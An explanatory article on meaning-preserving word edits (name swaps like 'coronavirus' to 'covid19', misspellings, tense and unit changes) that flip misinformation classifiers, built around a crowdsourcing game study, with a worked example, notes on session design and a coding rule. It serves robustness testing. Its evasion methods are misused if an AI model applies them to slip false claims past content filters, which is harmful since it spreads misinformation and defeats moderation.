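# Hand-made word edits that change a misinformation classifier's verdict: the kinds, how they work, and how to test for them

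## What the classifier reads, and what counts as a meaning-preserving edit

A misinformation classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a label, false or genuine, with a probability. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled, and social media companies use such models to decide which posts to block or pass to a human moderator. The label can depend on wording as well as content, so changing a few words can sometimes turn "false" into "genuine" without changing the claim. Testers collect such edits to learn what a classifier relies on, and developers use them to fix it.

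*A Game for Crowdsourcing Adversarial Examples for False Information Detection* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2022) describes a game in which players reworded false tweets about COVID-19 until a classifier labelled them real news. One player changed a tweet's description of milk sweets from "older then [sic] 48 hours" to "older then 2 days". Both versions make the same claim, so a fact-check of one settles the other. The game's classifier used word counts, which don't capture this equivalence. In those counts, the edit removes "48" and "hours" and adds "days". Whether this changes the score, and in which direction, depends on the labels those words appeared with in the training texts.

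### From text to score

That classifier was a linear model on TF-IDF features, the simplest of the three designs in the study. Every word in the training texts gets its own column in a table, and a new text becomes a row of numbers. TF-IDF is a way of filling in the row: it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. In the version that scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* sets out (scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for machine learning), the factor for a word t is

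ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where n is the number of texts and df(t) the number that contain t. The game's training set had 6,420 posts, so a word found in 3,000 of them would get a factor of about 1.8, and a word found in only 5 would get about 8. The library then scales the row to length 1. The classifier multiplies each entry by a weight learned in training and adds up the results.

Most of what an edit can do to such a model follows from the table. Word order has no effect. "Hour" and "hours" have separate columns, so the model treats them as unrelated. The library ignores any word that never occurred in training, including most misspellings, because it has no column. By default, scikit-learn also drops one-character words, so "2 days" would lose its "2" while "48 hours" would keep its "48".

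An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order. For each word, it looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers adjusted in training, and uses it to update a running state. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a typical LSTM classifier with vectors of 32 numbers. One pass runs forwards through the text and another backwards, each ending in a state of 128 numbers, and a last layer turns the two states into a probability for each label. An edit to one word can therefore change the effect of its neighbours, which never happens in a plain linear model. But "hours" and "days" still have separate vectors, and training on only a few thousand posts may never bring them close together.

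The third design, a transformer, reads word pieces. The study used DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Its tokeniser splits the text into words and fragments from a fixed list, and the network then adjusts each piece's vector based on all the others. These models first train on large amounts of general text, where "hours" and "days" appear in similar contexts, so they start out representing the two words as somewhat similar.

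They are still vulnerable to misspellings. BERT's tokeniser splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which is harmless, but it breaks the misspelling "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", and according to *Noisy Text Data* (2020) the combined vectors of those fragments do not resemble the vector for "nature". How a word is split depends on the tokeniser. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that one tokeniser may keep "dogs" whole while another splits off the "s", and that a tokeniser built from web text is more likely to have an entry for the typo "teh" than one built from edited prose. Some tokenisers also group digits, while others separate them. The LSTM that Przybyła and colleagues built uses BERT's tokeniser, so a tester should check which tokeniser a classifier uses rather than guess from the type of network.

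The damage a typo does depends heavily on which word it falls in. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a test on sentiment analysis (telling positive text from negative), one typo in the most influential word cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in the least influential word left it at 91.7%. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites a 2007 experiment on news stories and newsgroup posts in which scattered errors in up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected to classifiers that count words. That result may not hold for tweets, because the false posts in the game's dataset average about 22 words, which leaves few others to make up for a lost one.

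### Flips, adversarial examples and queries

A flip is a change in the classifier's label caused by an edit. The usual threshold is a probability of 0.5, though most of the game's challenges asked players to reach 70% "real". Confidence is the probability the classifier gives a label. In the game study it always means the probability of "real", so a confidence of 14% means the classifier labels the text false. Przybyła and colleagues instead score how likely a text is to be non-credible, so comparing figures requires checking which probability each one reports.

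An adversarial example is a text that someone has edited so that the classifier's label changes but the correct label does not. A changed label is not sufficient, because adding "not" to a false claim may make it true, and the new label would then be correct. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. That is too loose for misinformation, because adding a three-letter word like "not" can reverse a claim's meaning.

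A meaning-preserving edit leaves the text making the same claim, so that the same fact-check applies. This is a stricter demand than an unchanged correct label. Turning "48 hours" into "3 days" might well leave a false claim false, but a fact-checker would have a new claim to look into. (How strict to be about sameness is itself in dispute.)

A query is one submission of a text to the classifier to see its output. Some systems return only a label, so a person editing the text sees no sign of progress until an edit flips it. Others also return the confidence, which lets the person tell after every small change whether it helped.

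Przybyła and colleagues give an example in which the labels concern propaganda, not falsehood. An LSTM gave 94.76% to the label "propaganda" for a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left". An automated attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples by trying many edits, tested 26 rewordings and replaced "Despite" with "Given". This changed the label to "no propaganda", with 54.65%. The researchers count this as a small change in meaning. A stricter judge could object that "despite" concedes a point, while "given" offers a reason.

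A word-level edit adds, deletes or replaces whole words, such as replacing "Despite" with "Given". Replacing a word with another form or spelling of the same word also counts. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, divide changes into character, word and sentence changes, and would class a misspelling as a character change. But a reader can see a misspelling, and a model that counts words treats it as a different word, so it makes sense to group it with the other word replacements.

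When Altıntaş and colleagues replace a Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, the reader sees no difference, but the computer receives a different character code. This tests how the software handles character codes and reveals little about how much the model depends on vocabulary. A full paraphrase, by contrast, changes so much at once that a tester cannot tell which change moved the score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

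The linear model is simple enough to follow by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the standard method in their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. It adds up the weights of the words present, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the sum s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^-s).

The model below is invented. It outputs the probability that a text is "real", so a negative weight pushes the text towards "false". The bias is +0.6. "Coronavirus" has a weight of -1.2, "cure" -0.9, "discovered" -0.3 and "covid19" +0.4, and every other word has a weight of 0. The example leaves out the TF-IDF factors to keep the sums short.

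| Text | s | Probability of "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists discovered a cure for coronavirus | 0.6 - 0.3 - 0.9 - 1.2 = -1.8 | 14% |
| Scientists discovered a cure for covid19 | 0.6 - 0.3 - 0.9 + 0.4 = -0.2 | 45% |
| Scientists discovered a cuer for covid19 | 0.6 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 67% |
| Scientists discover a cuer for covid19 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 73% |

At a threshold of 0.5 the label flips with the misspelling. At the game's 70% it takes the change of tense as well.

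The three edits work in two ways. "Covid19" replaces a word that lowers the score for "real" with one that raises it. "Cuer" and "discover" have no weight, so they help only by removing words that lowered the score. The result also depends on the model's bias, which leans towards "real". With a bias of -0.6, the same edits would bring the score for "real" to only 45%, and the label would not change.

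Percentages are also a poor way to compare edits. Misspelling "cure" adds 0.9 to s wherever it comes in the sequence. As the first edit, it would raise the probability by 15 points, from 14% to 29%, but after the switch to "covid19" it raises it by 22. A tester who has only the probabilities p can calculate s as ln(p/(1 - p)) and compare edits on that scale. In a real TF-IDF model, an edit's effect on s is only approximately the same at each point in the sequence, because the row is scaled to length 1 and removing one word slightly increases the values of the others.

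The model's weights reflect which word forms were associated with false texts in the training data. The model uses no medical knowledge, so it would give the same 14% even if scientists really had discovered a cure.

### Why word forms carry so much weight

Classifiers can learn this kind of dependence from real training sets. *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the training set used in the game. Its genuine posts come from official and other verified Twitter accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization, and its false ones from fact-checking sites and social media, so the labels follow the habits of different writers. "Covid19" is the most frequent word in the genuine posts, and "coronavirus" is the most frequent in the false ones, where "covid19" comes second. A linear model of the kind used in the game reached an F1 score of 93% on this data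 (F1 combines the share of false texts a model catches with the share of its "false" verdicts that are right; here it is averaged over both labels). Players in the game found that changing "coronavirus" to "covid19" usually raised the confidence a lot, probably because the official accounts often use the hashtag #COVID19.

Sometimes a word and a label almost always appear together. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker in one dataset, all labelled "True", and 78 of them contained his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and others in the test set, where a classifier can label them from the name alone. When Wu and Hooi tested only on events absent from training, using a related dataset, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3%, which is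 better than chance with four possible labels but too low to be much use.

Word choice often predicts the label in misinformation datasets. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) gave a simple model only the 40 most frequent words of each dataset and flagged 12 datasets in which those words predicted the label too well. In one of them, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false. Their reviewers also judged that, across 29 datasets, at least half the claims cannot be assessed without looking up evidence. A classifier that sees only the text cannot properly assess those claims, so any correct verdicts on them must come from cues such as word choice, or from luck.

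Larger models have the same problem. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained several transformers on the game's dataset, where the best reached an F1 score of 98%. On 200 COVID-19 tweets from another collection, none of the transformers trained on the full dataset scored above 40%, and the one that had scored highest on the game's dataset labelled about four-fifths of the genuine tweets false. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since the second collection's annotators rated how far a tweet appeared to contain false information, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

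Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, produced the effect on purpose. They had a language model rewrite texts in simple or complex words, then arranged the data so that the link between word choice and label in training was reversed in the test. Average accuracy for a BERT classifier dropped from 78.1% to 7.0%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to predict the label from word choice. This is an artificial worst case, but it isolates the cause. Accuracy barely changed for two language models that were prompted rather than trained on the labelled texts (Mistral went from 53.9% to 54.3% and Llama 3 from 58.8% to 56.9%). Neither was much better than guessing to begin with, and both are far behind the models of late 2026.

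Dependence on word forms is a practical weakness in a content filter. Przybyła and colleagues imagine a false headline about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire in a Ukrainian power plant. The filter blocks it, so the writer replaces "approaching" with "coming" and submits it again. After each rejection, the writer knows to try another wording and can do so as many times as the service allows. People who believe a false claim can also evade the filter unintentionally. They repeat the claim in their own words, with their own abbreviations and typing errors, and a filter that has learned one set of word forms will miss some of those copies.

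## Collecting edits from people

To collect edits, a tester needs texts, people to edit them, a target to reach and rules about what may change, all of which affect the edits people make. Cegin and colleagues modelled their misinformation game on *Trick Me If You Can*, a project in which Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia writers for questions that people could answer but a computer would get wrong. The writers saw the computer's guesses as they typed, with the words behind each guess highlighted. The misinformation game gave players similar feedback but had them reword existing tweets, which makes the results easier to analyse because each edit can be compared with its original.

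### Choosing the texts

The game used 41 tweets from the 10,700-item COVID-19 dataset of Patwa and colleagues. The researchers started with the validation set, which is separate from the training posts and contains 1,020 false items. They kept tweets that the classifier correctly labelled false and dropped any shorter than 90 characters. Then they manually removed ambiguous claims and tweets that consisted mostly of names and places.

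These filters make sense because a text the classifier already gets wrong has no correct verdict to flip, a very short text has few words to change, and a string of names is hard to reword without changing the claim. But the game only tested flips from false to real. To find out whether rewording can get a genuine post blocked, a tester also needs genuine texts.

Most of the players were going to be Slovak, so the researchers passed over datasets about other countries' politics and chose a topic the players knew. This was sensible, since someone who doesn't know a subject can easily change a claim without noticing. The drawback of a single topic is that the same words keep coming up, so a player who discovered that "covid19" scores better than "coronavirus" could reuse the swap in many tweets. The choice of topic probably helped make renaming the most common kind of edit in the game.

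The software assigned tweets at random, and a player could get the same tweet up to four times, each time as a different type of challenge. The 125 analysed challenges cover at most 41 texts, or about three challenges per text, so they are less independent than challenges on 125 separate texts would be, especially when a player returned to a tweet already knowing what had worked.

### The target and the score

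There were four types of challenge:

| Challenge | Target for "real" | Tries | Hints | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 70% | unlimited | yes | 10 |
| Limited tries | 70% | 9 to 17 | yes | 11 to 13 |
| Random target | 50% to 70% | unlimited | yes | 7 to 10 |
| No hints | 70% | unlimited | no | 18 to 20 |

The tweets started with an average confidence of 6.35%. On the logarithmic scale from the worked example, a tweet at that level has to rise by about 2.7 to reach 50% and by about 3.5, roughly a third more, to reach 70%. The higher target makes players find more edits for each tweet, which helps someone collecting a variety of edits. It also means that the game's success rate is not a flip rate, because a tweet that a player brought to 65% in a classic challenge counted as a failure if the player then gave up, even though its label had changed.

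After every submission, the game showed the classifier's confidence and its change since the previous version, in green for a rise and red for a fall. A player who changed three words before submitting saw only their combined effect. This feedback makes flips easier to find, but it also steers people towards edits that affect this particular classifier. The software saved every submission, so the researchers could later study how players had searched as well as their final versions.

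Players saw only their latest version and the original. They tended to forget which version had scored best, made more edits than they needed, and asked for a button to go back. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues let participants undo and redo their edits. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had more than 220 people rewrite statements to change a model's prediction, and showed each person all their earlier attempts, with the label and confidence for each.

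### What hints do

To give a hint, the game estimated the effect of removing each word and highlighted the most influential one. It deducted a point for each hint because the researchers worried that heavy use would bias the edits. They pooled the results from the four types of challenge, so the results don't show how much difference the hints made.

In a controlled experiment, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people were randomly assigned to groups of about 25 and edited hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence that a review was fake, or that it was genuine. One classifier was a linear model on TF-IDF features, much like the one in the game. In practice rounds, people without hints flipped 8.2% of the reviews, while people who saw the words highlighted according to their weights flipped 36.7%. In test rounds without highlights, the two groups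 flipped 15.0% and 16.0%, respectively. The hints helped a great deal while they were visible, but people learned little from them that they could use later.

The highlights also narrowed the edits. Over 40% of all changes were to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, about twice the share an even spread would give. This suits a tester who wants as many flips as possible, but one who wants to discover weaknesses should probably run some sessions without highlights, since they lead people to what the model's weights already reveal.

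The benefit of general information about the model lasted longer. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate a BERT classifier, then showed people the linear model's 20 strongest words for each label, along with highlights. In later rounds without this help, these people flipped the classifier's verdict on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had any help.

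*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) compared several forms of help on a sentiment classifier. Edits made without help flipped the label least often, and highlights or a program's list of suggested replacements improved the rate. The two researchers were their own test subjects in this pilot, so it adds only a little to the controlled result.

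### Limits on how much people may change

The game rejected any version longer than 280 characters. It also capped the edit distance from the original at 0.7 times the original's length, to prevent what the researchers call excessive cheating. This limit might stop a player from replacing the whole text, but it is loose enough to let them reverse the claim. It allows 140 single-character edits in a 200-character tweet, while changing "48 hours" to "2 days" takes 6 and inserting "not" with a space takes 4.

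Tightening the limit wouldn't help. A cap of 10 edits would still let "not" through, and it would block two harmless changes of units in the same tweet. Edit distance can therefore only serve as a rough filter before someone reads the texts. Arora and colleagues used it this way, discarding a review if the changes, counted in words, exceeded 0.9 of its length or if the editor had deleted half the original words. They then checked the rest by hand.

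Rules about meaning have a much larger effect on the results. Mozes and colleagues had 43 paid crowdworkers attack a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The workers flipped the verdict on 86% of the reviews when they could swap in any words they liked, but only 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The same workers did both tasks against the same classifier, but tiredness may explain part of the drop because the stricter task always came last. The work took 111 minutes on average, when the researchers had expected less than an hour. Readers therefore need to know the rules, and whether anyone enforced them, to interpret a success rate.

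### Players, instructions and rewards

The game's 17 players were Slovak nationals aged 20 to 50, 13 men and 4 women, with backgrounds in IT and some knowledge of false information detection. The researchers checked the 130 edited texts by hand and found only two in which the information had changed. They credit this to the players' discipline in following the rules. The limit on edit distance was too loose to have had much effect.

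Other groups may need closer supervision. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) reports on paid workers who reworded sentences under 13 set-ups. With the standard instructions, 26% of their paraphrases failed to preserve the meaning. In the whole collection, 7% of the workers wrote a quarter of the incorrect paraphrases, while the best 30% wrote none. Screening people with a short trial may therefore be more efficient than writing longer instructions.

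Mozes and colleagues also gave their strict task to academic researchers in language technology, who flipped the classifier's verdict less often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers may simply have followed the rules more carefully.

The examples in the instructions influence what people write. Jiang and colleagues showed some workers examples that only swapped words, and showed others examples that also rearranged the sentence. The workers who saw only word swaps preserved the meaning more often (90% against 74%), but their paraphrases stayed closer to the original wording. The game's players watched a seven-minute video of someone playing, with commentary. They could have copied edits from it, so how often a kind of edit appears in the game is weak evidence of how often people would think of it unprompted.

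The text people start from also affects their edits. When Jiang and colleagues gave each worker's paraphrase to the next worker to paraphrase in turn, the wording became more varied, but correctness declined along the chain. A player who edits the same tweet fifteen times similarly risks drifting from the claim. Keeping the original tweet at the top of the screen, as the game did, is an easy precaution.

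Rewards seem to matter less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues paid some workers a five-cent bonus for matching another worker's paraphrase, paid others the same bonus for writing a unique one, and gave the rest no bonus. They found no substantial difference in correctness or variety, though larger bonuses might work. In the game, the leaderboard motivated some players to continue so that they could overtake others. This yields more data, but competitive people probably contribute too large a share of it. Players earned points for reaching the target, and a reused trick earned as many points as a new one.

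A game can also reward players for writing claims that fool others. In *Fool Me Twice* (2021), players write plausible claims based on Wikipedia, and other players try to spot the false one, with clues available at a penalty. Far fewer of the resulting examples can be solved by shortcuts than in other popular datasets of this type. The number of clues players use also measures how hard each claim is. In the misinformation game, a second group of players could similarly judge whether each edited tweet still makes the original claim.

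### What the game produced

The game ran for two weeks, with about 17 hours of play. After removing the two texts with changed information and three challenges that players had skipped immediately, the researchers had 125 to analyse. Players reached the target in 80 of them, or 64%. That comes to about 13 minutes of play for each success. (Cegin and colleagues call all the edited texts "adversarial samples", including the failures.)

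The researchers counted 1,530 word substitutions, 188 deletions and 187 additions, so about four-fifths of the edits were substitutions. Of all the edits, 66.8% raised the classifier's confidence in "real". The share was 69.72% in successful challenges and 58.4% in failed ones.

The 66.8% is weak evidence of skill, because a tweet that starts at 6% contains mostly wording that counts against "real", so even random replacements might raise the score more often than they lower it. The comparison between successes and failures is more informative, though the gap of 11 points is modest. The three percentages also imply that about three-quarters of the steps belong to successful challenges, which works out at roughly 18 steps per success and 11 per failure. Players who failed therefore made fewer edits as well as somewhat worse ones.

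### What successful players did differently

Cegin and colleagues describe four habits of the successful players.

The best players used all seven kinds of edit at some point. Weaker players often used only one or two, mostly abbreviations and changes to phrases, and got stuck once they had exhausted those.

The more successful players made small changes, checked the score, and repeated whatever had helped wherever else it fitted. They also carried tricks over from one tweet to the next, but kept looking for new ones. Some less successful players relied entirely on tricks that had worked before and gave up once they had used them everywhere they could.

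Successful players did not just follow the hints but more often worked on the surrounding phrase or the tense of the sentence. Weaker players changed the highlighted words one at a time, submitting after each change, and found each step harder than the last. Neighbouring words barely affect each other in a linear model, so the benefit of the broader edits must have come from the weights of the other words. Successful players may have done better because they considered more of the tweet.

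Participants spent an average of 9 minutes 46 seconds on each successful challenge. The published average for failed challenges is 3 minutes 4 seconds, but this is inconsistent with the average of 8 minutes 16 seconds for all challenges. If the other two figures are right, failed challenges took about five and a half minutes on average, which is still much shorter than successful ones.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The researchers did not randomly assign players to use many or few kinds of edits, and they identified the habits by looking back at players whose results they already knew. Cause and effect could also run the other way. A player may buy hints because a tweet is difficult, and one who gives up early has less time to show patience or try a fourth kind of edit. The experiment by Arora and colleagues casts further doubt on the point about hints,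 because its participants did much better with highlights than without them. Those highlights covered many words and were free, so both results can be right, but heavy use of hints may well have been a result of trouble in the game rather than its cause.

Cegin and colleagues conclude that players need all seven kinds of edit to avoid getting stuck and finish a challenge. This is too strong, because the fastest success took 24 seconds, which is hardly enough time to use all seven. Variety probably helps over many tweets, because different edits work on different tweets.

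### Which words people replace

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined the film-review edits from the strict task. Of the 170 edited reviews, they analysed those in which independent readers found the overall sentiment unchanged. They compared the workers' edits with those made by four automated attacks on the same reviews.

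People replace words with slightly rarer ones. The original word was typically about 1.8 times as common in the classifier's training data as its replacement, compared with 4 to 12 times for the automated attacks. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of three of the four automated attacks, judging by the distance between the words' vectors. Human edits are therefore useful for testing how a classifier handles ordinary vocabulary. An automated attack may instead succeed by finding a word so rare that the classifier has hardly learned it.

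A word's influence on the model had little to do with how early people replaced it (correlation -0.05), even though the screen highlighted influential words. Reviews in which people had replaced more influential words flipped more often, but this correlation was also fairly weak, at 0.26. Besides finding an important word, the editor needs a replacement that fits and scores better.

About 23% of the words people replaced carried sentiment, such as "like" or "great", compared with 16% to 22% for the programs. Only the difference from the 16% program was statistically significant. People replaced words at the beginning and end of a review more often than in the middle, perhaps because readers pay more attention to those parts. But changes in the middle affected the classifier's confidence about as much, so a tester could ask people to look at the middle of a long text, where they may be overlooking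 equally effective edits.

Changes in confidence were largest in the early rounds of edits and much smaller after about the sixth, though workers had to complete at least 15. People may run out of good ideas, but part of the decline could come from the percentage scale, on which a score near 0% or 100% barely moves. Stopping everyone after six rounds would save time but probably lose the harder flips, because successes in the misinformation game needed around 18 word changes.

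It is unclear how far these habits carry over to misinformation. Mozes and colleagues used one dataset of informal film reviews and had no information about the workers' language skills. The workers could only replace words, while the game's players could also add and delete them. A false tweet is also shorter than most reviews, and its claim depends on more of its words, such as numbers and names, so an editor has less freedom.

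### Signs of a badly designed session

Frustration is the easiest sign to measure. Players gave a rating from 1 to 5 after completing or skipping each challenge. Successful challenges averaged 4.21 and unsuccessful ones 2.43. Some of that gap is disappointment at losing, but the players' comments also point to faults in the design. Random assignment sometimes gave them the same tweet several times in a row, or a hard one before they had learned how to play. They wanted a practice level instead of the video. The best players complained that the game became too easy, and the researchers suggest retraining the classifier on the collected edits to make the game harder.

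Ratings alone don't show whether a player was frustrated or indifferent. The participants in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* also answered questions about their motivation, the task's difficulty and their strategy, and had to pass attention checks. Answers about strategy are worth comparing with the saved submissions, since people don't always know what they did.

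Leaving out skipped texts distorts the results in a less visible way. If people abandon the hard texts after a few seconds, excluding those texts raises the success rate and skews the collection toward edits to easy texts. The game's researchers left out only three such challenges, and counting all three as failures would lower the success rate only from 64% to 62.5%. The effect could be considerable in a larger session with paid workers, who lose money by persisting.

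A tester can detect repeated use of one trick by counting how many different replacements the session produced and how many people contributed each. Eighty successes that all depend on "covid19" reveal only one weakness. Variety also matters when retraining the classifier on the edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives a mathematical argument that training on edits to only a few of the relevant features can leave a model worse off than adding no training data, and warns that this can happen when workers rely on simple patterns. The argument concerns edits that change the correct label, so it doesn't transfer directly to edits that preserve meaning. It is still a reason to check a collection's variety before its size, and to give the same text to several people, as You and Lowd planned to do, to see whether they find different ways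 to flip the verdict.

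## Sorting the edits into kinds

To judge how varied a collection of edits is, a tester has to decide which edits count as the same. Changing "48 hours" to "2 days" and changing "a week" to "7 days" involve different words, but a developer would probably fix both weaknesses the same way. Cegin and colleagues describe the edits from their game at two levels. The lower level has three basic steps: adding, deleting or replacing a word. The upper level has seven kinds of edit, which they call "strategy steps" and which describe how the new wording relates to the old.

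Changing "48 hours" to "2 days" takes two basic steps, one for each word, but it is a single change of units. A tester can use the basic steps to see which words the model's input gains and loses. The tester also needs the kind of edit to know what to check, which here is whether the two amounts are equal, and the developer needs it to know what to repair.

| Edit kind | What the player does | All uses | Uses in successful texts | Share in successful texts (calculated) |
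|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Replaces a name with another name for the same thing | 112 | 77 | 69% |
| Abbreviations | Shortens a word, or writes a short form out in full | 90 | 58 | 64% |
| Phrases | Adds, deletes or replaces one or more words in a phrase | 71 | 58 | 82% |
| Spelling | Misspells a word, or corrects a misspelling | 48 | 37 | 77% |
| Tense | Changes the tense of the sentence | 47 | 33 | 70% |
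| Singular/plural | Switches a noun between singular and plural | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| Units | Changes a unit and the number that goes with it | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| All kinds | | 421 | 306 | 73% |

Successful texts are those that reached the game's target. The study's name for the first kind is "obfuscation of names", though most readers would recognise "covid19" at once.

### What the counts can support

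The last column of the table credits every edit in a successful text, even one that made things worse, so it is not a success rate. Players combined edits, averaging 3.8 uses of the seven kinds per successful text, and each text succeeds or fails as a whole. About 30% of the basic steps in successful challenges did not raise the confidence.

Each kind's share should be compared with 73%, the share of all edits that are in successful texts. A kind with no effect would also come out near 73% if players spread it evenly. Singular/plural has the highest share, but its 24 uses in successful texts are only 3 more than an even spread would give. A chi-squared test on the whole table gives a p-value of about 0.15, so gaps this large would appear about one time in seven even if the kinds did not differ. The evidence is weaker still because the test assumes that the uses are independent, and they are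 not, since the same 17 players made all of them.

Players' reasons for choosing their edits also affect the shares. A stuck player may try one abbreviation after another, which would put abbreviations in failed texts even if each one helped a little. To measure the effect of one kind of edit, a tester needs pairs of consecutive submissions that differ by a single edit of that kind, and can then average the change in the score on the logarithmic scale. The game's saved submissions may contain many such pairs, but Cegin and colleagues do not publish how much any kind of edit changes the classifier's confidence.

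The counts also give little support to the observation that weaker players relied mostly on phrases and abbreviations, although Cegin and colleagues cite them for it. Phrase edits account for only 13 of the 115 uses in the failed texts, fewer than names (35), abbreviations (32) or tense (14). The observation could still be true, because the counts separate texts by outcome rather than by player, and weaker players sometimes succeeded.

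It is also unclear how many of the edits the seven kinds cover. The researchers counted 1,905 basic steps but only 421 uses of the seven kinds. Much of the difference could be because a phrase edit can take several steps and players may have reversed some changes. Some steps may also fit none of the kinds.

### Faults in the published examples

Cegin and colleagues illustrate each kind with an original and an edited text. Three of the seven pairs have obvious faults:

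- The misspelling example changes "apperaing" to "appearing", so it corrects an error. This fits the definition, which covers both directions, but not the label "Misspellings".
- The singular/plural example has the same text in both columns, with "avoid salads" each time.
- The abbreviation example changes "72 hours" to "72h hours". Either the player forgot to delete "hours" or someone made a mistake when copying the text.

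Three other examples do not isolate the kind of edit they are meant to show. The tense example changes "post that compares" to "post is comparing", which is still in the present tense and also turns a fragment into a sentence. The name example replaces "coronavirus" with "covid19" but also adds the word "which". The phrase example, from "Cure for Corona Virus" to "Treatment for #covid19!", includes a change of name, and a treatment is not necessarily a cure. Only the units example has no such problems.

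These may be slips in preparing the paper, in which case the counts could still be right. But anyone who trains coders on the examples will pass on the confusion. The study also reports no measure of agreement between coders, so we can't tell whether a second person would have found 112 changes of name.

### A rule for ambiguous edits

The most successful edit in the game, changing "coronavirus" to "covid19", is hard to classify. It replaces one name with another, but "covid" is also a kind of abbreviation, and "covid19" without the hyphen is a variant spelling. Cegin and colleagues count it as a name edit but give no rule for edits that fit more than one kind. The following procedure would classify most of them.

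The first step is to split the rewrite into the smallest edits that a coder could undo one at a time without breaking the grammar or changing the claim. Changing "48 hours" to "2 days" counts as one edit, because undoing only half of it would change the claim to "48 days" or "2 hours".

Then ask these questions about each edit, in order, and stop at the first yes:

1. Does a number change together with its unit? Code it as units.
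2. Is it the same form of the same word, written differently, including changes to hyphens and spaces? Code it as spelling.
3. Is one version a standard short form of the exact words in the other? Code it as an abbreviation.
4. Is it the same noun, switched between singular and plural? Code it as singular/plural.
5. Is it the same verb in another form? Code it as tense.
6. Does one name for a particular person, place, organisation, disease or event replace another? Code it as names.
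7. If none of these applies, code it as a phrase edit.

The phrase kind has to come last because its published definition (adding, deleting or replacing one or more words) also covers all the other kinds.

| Edit | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "coronavirus" to "covid19" | Names | "Covid19" is short for "coronavirus disease 2019", which is not what the original says |
| "coronavirus disease 2019" to "covid19" | Abbreviations | The short form stands for exactly these words |
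| "covid-19" to "covid19" | Spelling | Only the hyphen changes |
| "72 hours" to "72h" | Abbreviations | The number stays the same |
| "World Health Organization" to "WHO" | Abbreviations | The abbreviation question comes before the name question |
| "sweets" to "candy" | Phrases | An ordinary noun is not a name |
| "Cure for Corona Virus" to "Treatment for covid19" | Phrases and names | A coder can undo either change alone |

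The order of the questions is partly arbitrary, and another tester could reasonably put names before abbreviations, but everyone should use the same order and publish it. Testers should record in a separate column whether each edit kept the meaning, so that changing "48 hours" to "3 days" still counts as a units edit even though it failed.

The rule puts the "coronavirus" edits in the same kind as the study does, but perhaps not the "covid-19" edits. Players changed both terms to "covid19", and Cegin and colleagues do not publish how often players changed each one. If 20 of the 112 name edits only removed a hyphen, names would fall to 92, barely ahead of abbreviations at 90, and spelling would rise to 68. Moving a few more would change the ranking, but not the combined total for these three kinds. They make up 250 of the 421 uses, or 59%, so most of the edits gave the same thing another name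 or wrote it another way.

Two people should code the edits independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Yan, Lin and Chung (2022), in *Are Mutated Misinformation More Contagious?*, did this for 500 pairs of tweets and news texts, and the first two coders agreed on 82% of them. The usual way to allow for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Two coders who assigned the seven kinds at random, in the proportions found in the game, would agree on 18% of edits. Agreement on 80% would then give a kappa of 0.76. The formula can also expose reporting problems. Yan and colleagues describe a yes-or-no judgement and report a kappa of 0.783, but with 82% agreement on two categories kappa cannot exceed about 0.65. They may have calculated it over more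 categories.

If coders keep confusing two kinds of edit, merging them may help. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a study of the fact-checking notes that Twitter users write, sorted misinformation by topic. Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.338 with 60 topics to 0.431 with 42, which is still moderate. Merging names with abbreviations would probably help coders too, but the two may need different repairs, so it makes sense to code them separately and merge them only when reporting, if agreement is poor.

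### Two other schemes

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) sorts edits into six types based on what fact-checkers see. It uses them to measure how much edits degrade claim matching, which means finding an existing fact-check for a new post. A valid edit has to convey the same claim and leave the fact-check applicable, much like a meaning-preserving edit. It also has to look like something a social media user might write, which the game did not require.

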